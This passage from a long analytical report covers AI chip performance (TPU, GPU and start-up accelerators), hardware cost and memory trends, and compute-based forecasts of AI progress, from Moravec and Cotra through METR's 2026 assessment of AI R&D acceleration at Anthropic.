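| Plain layered network 0 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
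| Plain layered network 1 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM 0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network 0 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 2.7 | 71.0 |

On average, weighted by how much Google used each kind of network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the K80 graphics chip. The K80 did badly partly because answers had to arrive quickly. Chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, but collecting those requests takes time, and the developers of one network wanted 99% of answers within seven milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 reached 37% of its top speed and the TPU reached 80%.

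Google justified the project by energy use. Excluding the host server's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the Intel processor and 25 to 29 times as much as the K80. With the server included, its work per watt was 17 to 34 times the Intel processor's and 14 to 16 times the K80's.

The Intel processor was at a disadvantage because it ran its networks in floating-point arithmetic. When the team rewrote one network to use 8-bit numbers on the processor, the network ran about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would reduce the TPU's overall speed advantage from 29-fold to about eightfold. All but one of the team had worked on the TPU, but they reported this weakness themselves. Even an eightfold lead is far larger than any the Lisp machines achieved.

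The LSTM results show that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from memory, could limit the TPU. Its external memory delivered only 34 billion bytes a second, so the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times to keep its multipliers busy. The first network in the table handled 200 requests at once, so it used each weight 200 times, 15% of what was needed, and reached 13% of peak speed. Four of the six networks were short of bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast on average, while a grid four times as large would have made it slightly slower. A 600 × 600 matrix takes nine passes through the original grid, for a total of 18 microseconds. The larger grid needs four passes, but they take 32 microseconds in total.

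### Matrix units in graphics chips

Nvidia responded to the demand for neural-network arithmetic by adding matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its graphics processing units (GPUs). The V100 of 2017 has 640 tensor cores and 5,120 ordinary cores. An ordinary core does one multiply-add per clock cycle, while a tensor core does 64, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third. At 1.53 billion cycles a second, the tensor cores perform 125 trillion operations a second, counting each multiply-add as two. That is about eight times what the ordinary cores can do at 32-bit precision. The tensor cores take 16-bit floating-point inputs and keep 32-bit sums, which is precise enough for training.

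The V100 had a higher peak speed than the first TPU and could do a much wider range of work. A researcher who invented a new kind of layer could write it for the chip's ordinary cores, and a physicist could use the same chip for simulations. Google made its second TPU more general than the first, giving it floating-point arithmetic and much faster memory so that it could train networks as well as run them. By the end of 2017 the two companies' chips were rather similar, though Nvidia's was easier to program for other work.

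### Price, energy and precision

Since the early 2010s, computing per dollar has grown about 32% a year across generations of AI chips, doubling about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) to $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

This example looks better than the trend, since 17-fold growth in six years is a doubling every year and a half. Part of the difference seems to come from the number format. At six times the price and 17 times the speed per dollar, the H100 would be about 100 times as fast as the P100, which matches its 8-bit speed divided by the P100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain per dollar is about half as large.

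Epoch AI says computation per watt grows by roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years. These figures conflict, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29% a year. The slower rate fits better with Epoch AI's own example, in which the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or growth of 32% a year.

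A good part of these gains came from lower precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so moving from 32 bits to 8 made chips about four times faster, and moving to 4 bits doubles their speed again. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so there is almost no room to reduce precision further. Future chips will have to improve mostly through smaller transistors and better designs, so price-performance may grow more slowly than it has in the past.

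### Memory and the links between chips

Peak speed has also become a worse guide to what a chip can do. From the A100 to the H100, peak 8-bit speed rose 3.2-fold and memory bandwidth only 1.7-fold, going by the specifications that Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, collected for eight kinds of AI hardware. A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which suits fast arithmetic. It generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on one H100:

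1. The weights take up 70 billion bytes, and the chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through them takes 21 milliseconds.
2. The arithmetic is two operations per weight, or 140 billion. At 1,979 trillion operations a second, it takes 0.07 milliseconds.
3. Reading therefore takes about 300 times as long as calculating, and the chip can produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user.

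Serving 300 users at once would balance the two, because each weight could then serve 300 tokens. But the chip also has to store data for the attention layers on every earlier token of each conversation. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model of this size, this takes 163,840 numbers per token. At 8-bit precision, an H100's 80 billion bytes of memory can hold the weights and the data for about 61,000 tokens in total, less than half of one conversation of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens.

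Developers reduce the time spent reading a model's weights by splitting the model among several chips. Eight chips can read the weights in an eighth of the time, but they have to exchange results in every layer, and each exchange causes a delay. Epoch AI, which modelled these effects, calls network delay a critical bottleneck. In its model, generation speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth doubles the speed. AI agents make the problem worse because they work through long tasks and keep returning to the same text. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the data stored for agents overflow the fast memory, so the system has to move the data between machines or into slower storage.

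In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replayed the work of real coding agents to measure how many agents a system could serve per megawatt, and reported the results in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely linked chips, served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, about 20 times as many as the older H200, according to the news site Forkast. Arithmetic per watt had improved only about threefold between the A100 and the B200, so most of the 20-fold gain must come from something else, such as faster links, more memory or better software. A system of eight AMD chips served 3,551 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis had set it up without AMD's tuning, and it lacked the links of a full rack.

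In November 2026, Li proposed in *Inference Performance Index* that Epoch AI rate chips for inference by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li reported that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only operations would therefore have missed a factor of about 1.8 in the growth.

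### TPUs and Nvidia chips in 2026

For years only Google could say how well TPUs performed, because it kept them in its own data centres. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in September, reported the first outside test of inference on a recent TPU, the TPUv7 or "Ironwood". The test used one open-weight language model, run at 8-bit precision on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300.

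| Speed for each user | Ironwood's cost per token, compared with the B200 | Compared with the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 34% lower | 49% lower |
| 100 tokens a second | 19% lower | 34% lower |

At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood was only 5% faster than the Nvidia chips, and at most other settings it was slower. It won because an hour on a TPU costs about 30% less than an hour on a B200, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. A price advantage is less durable than a speed advantage, since Nvidia could cut its prices.

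The test also covers only part of the market. Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's chips still lead in work that uses it, though the lower precision reduces quality somewhat. Nvidia's 72-chip rack produced about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, using software that has some chips read prompts and others write answers. Google uses such software internally but had not finished a version for outside users. Its engineers had also spent hundreds of hours tuning the programs in the test.

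Manufacturers are selling both kinds of chip as fast as they can make them. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, half of them Nvidia's. Nvidia's share of computing capacity was higher, at over 66%. Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips shipped in 2025. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of that year, mainly because of its own TPUs.

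TPU sales then accelerated. Broadcom, which supplies most TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing capacity doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, such figures are derived from company reports, prices and analysts' estimates. Most of the uncertainty ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out, and Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million.

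All the main designers outside China depend on the same few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all their chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory, which was probably the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Shortages make market shares harder to interpret, because a company that can't get enough of its preferred chip will buy its second choice. Some of the demand for alternatives may therefore disappear when supply catches up.

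### Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova

Several start-ups have addressed the memory problem by giving up some flexibility. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 billion bytes of memory on the wafer. The chip can read this memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. Groq's much smaller chip also keeps everything in on-chip memory, but it holds only 0.23 billion bytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs more than 300 chips. Groq's compiler schedules every step in advance, so the chip can omit most of the control logic.

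Golden and colleagues, at Harvard University and Meta, measured how long these machines took per token when running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with few requests at a time. They also measured how much power the machines drew when idle.

| Machine | Time per token, compared with the H100 | Idle power, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 80% |
| Groq | 30% | not given |
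| SambaNova SN-40 | 49% | 40% (earlier model) |
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 20% |

Cerebras was 4.4 times as fast as the H100 for a user waiting for an answer. The comparison is limited because Golden and colleagues tested Groq and SambaNova through the companies' online services and give no prices, and because the H100 dates from 2022. The Cerebras machine also uses a lot of power when idle, so it has to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy use per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

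In calculations for the 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage shrank as the number of simultaneous requests rose. Cerebras gave the best combination of speed and energy use for a few requests, but SambaNova, AMD, Google and Nvidia chips did better with more. Groq looked excellent until Golden and colleagues included the time its hundreds of chips spend communicating.

Software caused more trouble than the circuits did. Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a programming library with over 3,000 operations. Groq and SambaNova supported a few hundred of them. Groq's tools could take 75 minutes to prepare a model. Getting one Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

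Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU.

### How the lead compares with the Lisp machine's

The formula for how long a specialised machine's lead lasts gives very different results depending on how fast its rivals improve. The table uses an improvement rate of 8% a year for ordinary processors, the official US figure for 2008–2013, and 32% a year for AI chips, calculated from Epoch AI's doubling time.

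| Initial lead | Ordinary processors catch up in | Other AI chips catch up in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Ironwood's best result per dollar against the B200) | 5.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 4.4 times (Cerebras against the H100, for one user) | 19 years | 5.3 years |
| 15 times (first TPU against the K80) | 35 years | 9.8 years |
| 29 times (first TPU against the Intel processor) | 44 years | 12 years |

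In a similar calculation, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, equated a thousandfold lead in efficiency with 26 years of progress in ordinary processors, assuming efficiency gains of about 30% a year. At 8% a year, it would take 90 years. Either way, ordinary processors are very unlikely to displace AI chips as workstations displaced Lisp machines, unless they adopt the same kind of circuits. Intel has already added small matrix units to its server processors.

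A start-up's main competitor is the GPU, which is improving quickly and sells to a wide range of buyers, as workstations did in the 1980s. The formula probably overestimates how long a start-up's lead over GPUs would last. Steady growth of 32% a year would have taken almost ten years to close the gap between the K80 and the first TPU, but Nvidia closed it on paper in about two by adopting low precision and matrix units. Sun had done something similar on a smaller scale when it added an instruction for Lisp's type tags to an ordinary processor. A specialised chip maker can lose its lead in one generation if its best idea can be built into a small part of a GPU.

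Slower progress would help the narrow designs. If price-performance growth fell from 32% to 15% a year now that the gains from lower numerical precision are nearly exhausted, a 1.5-fold lead would last 2.9 years instead of 1.5. That is still a short time to design a chip, get it manufactured and persuade customers to adapt their software.

The comparison with Lisp machines is weakest on sales. In 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecast $220 billion for AI processors and accelerators in 2025, about 1,100 times as much without adjusting for inflation. Broadcom ships more TPUs on an average day than the 7,000 Lisp machines that one analyst counted worldwide in 1988. Google can afford to split its TPU line, and in April 2026 it announced separate chips for training and inference, according to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26*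 (2026). Google also uses many of the chips it designs, so it can pay for a new TPU without first winning over outside buyers, which Symbolics had to do.

A large market does not protect chip makers if demand falls, as it did for expert systems. A few companies now buy a large share of all AI chips, so every supplier would be hurt if two or three of them bought fewer. Nvidia and Google could probably survive this, but a start-up with one chip and a handful of customers might not, even if its chip were the fastest.

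Google's TPUs now have better software support than specialised chips from smaller makers. Google has spent years making PyTorch programs run on TPUs, and in 2026 it was preparing a version in which developers can select a TPU much as they would a GPU. Like Common Lisp, PyTorch also makes it easier for customers to leave specialised hardware, so they can try a TPU and go back to Nvidia. The main hope for smaller makers is that language models will write the software their chips lack. Golden and colleagues recommend this approach, and since AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, producing that software may be easier by the time a chip now in design reaches the market.

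### What a change of methods would strand

The first TPU entered service shortly before the transformer changed AI. In July 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, plain layered networks made up 61% of the TPU's work and LSTMs 29%. The TPU line survived because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Google had deliberately made the chip flexible enough to run networks it could not foresee. Lisp machines depended on a programming language and the kind of AI that used it. Relying on matrix multiplication is less risky, because it has been central to neural networks since the 1980s, but TPUs would be poorly suited to a method that relied on irregular calculations or scattered data. GPUs would handle such a method somewhat better because of their ordinary cores.

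Some newer chips are built for only one kind of network. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, which runs only transformers. Etched said eight of the chips could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the circuits for other kinds of network leaves more room for multipliers, but memory bandwidth still limits how fast any one user gets an answer. Transformers have dominated language modelling since about 2018, so such a chip could well earn back its cost. But it would be worth very little if another kind of network replaced transformers during the two or three years from initial design to large-scale sales.

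Taalas, another start-up, builds a single model into the circuit. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, and the company claims it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. By the same calculation as before, an H100 reading 8-bit weights from memory could generate at most about 420. The claimed speed is plausible because the chip never has to fetch its weights, but the owner can't replace the model with a better one. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, a year and a half before the chip. That may not matter for a fixed job such as transcribing speech or sorting messages, but for work that needs the best available model, the chip would be out of date at release, even if rival hardware improved slowly.

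## Forecasts of AI based on hardware trends

Some forecasters have used hardware trends to predict AI progress decades ahead, by estimating how much compute a human-level machine needs and when that much will be affordable. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their dates on the price of computing alone. Later forecasters also considered spending and better algorithms, and the most recent ones account for the use of AI to help develop AI.

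### From a compute requirement to a date

The calculation needs three numbers: the compute R that the capability requires, the compute C available today, and the factor g by which it grows each year. The two meet after

t = log(R/C) / log(g) years.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thinks that human-level AI will take 10^30 operations to train. GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23, so training runs would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 million. The table shows how long that would take, and how long it would take if the true requirement were ten times as high.

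| Yearly growth | Wait for 10^30 | Wait for 10^31 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times (doubling every two years) | 43 years | 50 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 times (the largest language models since 2020) | 9.3 years | 10.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 15 times (with algorithms improving threefold a year) | 5.5 years | 6.4 years | 10 months |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1/log₁₀(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor, whatever the size of the requirement. When growth is slow, the date therefore depends heavily on the requirement, which nobody knows well. Fast growth reduces this dependence, but it may not last. In the second row, chips that improve 32% a year in price-performance would supply only a 13-fold increase, and spending would have to rise 250,000-fold. If GPT-3's training run cost $5 million, the final run would cost more than $1 trillion.

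### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec had argued since 1976 that AI was short of computing power by a factor of about a million. To put a date on the end of the shortage, he needed a better estimate of what the brain does, and he chose the retina because robot vision programs did a similar job. The calculation he published in 1998 goes like this:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second.
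2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 calculations per second by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. By 1998 he was scaling by volume instead, which raised the estimate tenfold. He later explained that he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. His forecast hardly changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster in the meantime. In 1988 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2030, and in 1998 he expected this to happen in the 2020s.

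He also checked the estimate against chess. He rated Deep Blue's computing power at a thirtieth of the brain's, and thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because the fraction for Kasparov is a guess chosen after the match. The same reasoning applied to the much slower Deep Fritz would have given a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

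Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, instead estimated the brain's speed by counting its connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation.

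The next table compares the hardware forecasts with what happened. For the $1,000 machines, it uses a growth rate of 32% a year and Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which did 58 trillion 8-bit operations a second per $1,000 of its price.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date | Actual or projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), $10 million supercomputer | 10^13 | before 2010 | 2004 |
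| Moravec (1988), $1,000 computer | 10^13 | 2030 | by 2022 |
| Moravec (1998), $1,000 computer | 10^14 | 2020s | about 2024 |
| Kurzweil (1999), supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | about 2010 | about 2012 |
| Kurzweil (1999), $1,000 computer | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 | about 2043 |

The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes that Virginia Tech connected for about $6 million. The dates for $1,000 computers are generous, because they are based on peak speed at low precision and exclude the cost of the rest of the computer. Even so, Kurzweil's forecast for cheap hardware missed by more than 20 years, while Moravec's did well. Both had expected the rapid growth of the 1990s to continue or speed up, but it slowed down. Moravec's forecast was still close because his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, a difference that takes 19 years to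 cover at 32% growth a year.

Around 2005, supercomputers passed Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody used them to build a humanlike machine. Moravec had expected this, because he thought owners would keep such expensive computers for scientific work until that much power cost about $1,000. He also allowed time for development after the hardware arrived, and in 1999 he forecast robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

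Moravec's larger error was to underestimate the computation needed for learning. A 70-billion-parameter language model takes 140 billion operations per token to run, so a computer that performs 10^14 operations a second can do enough arithmetic for about 700 tokens a second. The same computer would need about 6,300 years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train robots on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, but even a computer that powerful would have needed more than six years to train GPT-4.

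Kurzweil's forecast for conversation has held up much better than his forecast for hardware. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind, but his deadline was 2029. He was wrong to tie his forecast to a $1,000 computer, because companies were willing to spend large sums on training and could share one expensive chip among hundreds of users.

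### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the cost of learning into the method. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, for the compute required:

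- **Lifetime** (5% weight): the operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10^15 a second for a billion seconds, this comes to 10^24.
- **Evolution** (10%): the operations in all the brains of our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10^41.
- **Neural networks** (65% in total): three anchors for a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, trained by the methods of 2020.
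- **Genome** (10%): a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The three neural-network anchors differ in horizon length, which is how long the model acts before it gets feedback on its performance. Training compute is the computation per second, times the seconds in each training example, times the number of examples. If each example takes a day instead of a second, training compute rises 86,400-fold.

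Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of American GDP. The combined forecast had a median date of 2052. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

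### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that comparisons with evolution and the brain do not constrain the date of general AI at all. The compute a task needs depends on the method, and nobody knows the method for general intelligence. The compute evolution used is what one very wasteful search needed, and the brain's speed is what one design needs on biological hardware. A new method could lower the requirement by a factor that can't be predicted from facts about brains. He expected that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to reach general intelligence, researchers would find a better method first.

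He also found the date suspicious. *Bio Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, reports that he cited "Platt's law", the observation that people tend to predict that strong AI is about 30 years away. A forecast made in 2020 for 2052 fits this pattern. The fit is a reason to check whether the inputs were adjusted to give a comfortable answer, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had written on his blog Cold Takes that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative. He replied to Yudkowsky that the framework was better at setting rough limits than at picking a year. He argued that if existing methods would probably work with some affordable amount of compute, a better method could only make the date earlier. Karnofsky thus conceded most of Yudkowsky's point about the median but kept the conclusion that transformative AI was likely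 within the century, which was still controversial in 2020.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the Bio Anchors forecast, despite its detail, depended on one or two growth rates, mainly Moore's law. Later evidence supports a version of this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

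### Where the 2052 date went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 update with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. The measured rate was 10.7-fold, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. Cotra had expected algorithms to contribute a factor of only 1.3.

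On a logarithmic scale, algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall in Cotra's forecast. Longer training runs, which she had not modelled, accounted for most of the rest. She was close on spending and chip prices, the parts of the forecast that concerned hardware.

Cotra's main source for algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measurement, which implies about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than an image classifier with a clear test. Keeping the original rate would have removed only about a third of her error on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten points out that progress looks slow when measured on a target researchers passed long ago. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

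Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The retrospectives provide only limited vindication because AI that meets Cotra's definition has not arrived, so they compare an old forecast with newer forecasts rather than with the event. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, and part of it may come from scale-dependent improvements, which would shrink if compute stopped growing.

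Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was probably too late, but so far not for the reason he gave. Language models reached their present level through larger training runs and many improvements to the same basic method, and even reasoning models are still transformers. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research made the more practical criticism in 2022 that Cotra had entered the growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was and hid how much it depended on algorithms.

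### Compute as one input among several

Newer forecasts still use effective compute as a measure of progress but have mostly stopped basing the compute requirement on the brain. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, adds to the usual definition of effective compute the condition that a team gets about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger scale.

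The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027" in 2025, uses effective compute in its forecasting model. The model first sets the level of effective compute at which AI can take over coding, then projects how compute, human researchers and AI assistance will raise effective compute to that level. The original version set the level using METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. But nobody knows what time horizon a fully automated programmer would have.

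Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added AI companies' revenue and uplift as two other ways to set the level in August. Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles. For example, if programmers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months.

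These forecasts change much more often than the hardware trend does. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would have pushed the dates back.

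### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic changed their forecast. From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

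METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure being lower: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

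*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. Training compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but a constant growth rate cannot explain a doubling of speed. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the claim about compute because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

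In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to estimate how much AI alone speeds up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

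They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best people in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

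| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

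The middle two methods have no separate term for hardware. They assume that whatever has driven the recent trend, including more compute, will continue for a year or so. The full model includes compute, and the AI Futures Project has said that it projects slower growth in compute and staff in later years. A slowdown around 2030 would hardly affect a forecast of 2027, but it would matter a lot if the current acceleration faded and the forecast returned to the 2030s.

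Most of these methods use figures from Anthropic or its employees, and all extend a trend that is only about a year old, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Whether compute limits automated research

A company that automates its researchers gains a huge amount of research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists describe the trade-off with a production function. If L is research labour, K is the compute for experiments, and both start at 1, the speed of progress is

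(0.45 × K^ρ + 0.55 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^0.45 × L^0.55. The table gives the speed of progress when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Research labour | Hard to replace compute (σ = 0.5) | Middle case (σ = 1) | Easy to replace compute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 13 | 35 |
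| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 45 | 318 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't make progress more than 2.2 times as fast. If σ is 2, compute barely limits progress.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at about 2.6 when they counted all research compute, but at about zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run. A σ near zero would make extra researchers almost useless without extra compute. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data cover only four companies and only human researchers. AI systems doing research might design better experiments or stop bad ones sooner, in which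 case the historical estimates would be too pessimistic.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and compute. Better algorithms slow later research by using up the easier ideas, but they also speed it up by producing more capable models. Progress would keep accelerating only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raised the rate of further gains by more than 1%, with both effects counted.

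Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They call the calculation rough and think the 9% figure has been rising, but warn that it could fall again if experiments, training runs or data became the bottleneck.

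Anthropic's compute kept growing during the acceleration, so METR's finding does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, a much shorter period than a claim of self-sustaining growth would cover.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses the middle case from the table, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough calculation gives the same result. If compute for experiments grows as fast as AI-assisted labour, labour supplies 55% of their joint effect, which reduces METR's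 80% to 44%.

This argument is about compute for experiments, while METR's statement was about compute for training, so both could be right. Part of the disagreement is also about whether to credit AI or the extra chips for a result that needs both, since according to Tadepalli the company buys the chips because of AI. The disagreement matters more in practice, because if experiments need that much hardware, a government could slow automated research by limiting research compute, as Tadepalli suggests.

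### What slower compute growth would do

Automation might not arrive before growth in compute slows. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated from models' time horizons, which were then doubling every 170 days, and projected that models would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. It warned that compute growth would probably begin to slow around the end of that period.

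*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that cheaper hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5 a year, rising investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined growth of about 11-fold a year. If investment levelled off, growth in effective compute would depend on whether algorithms kept improving at the same rate or slowed in proportion to compute.

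| Scenario | Growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
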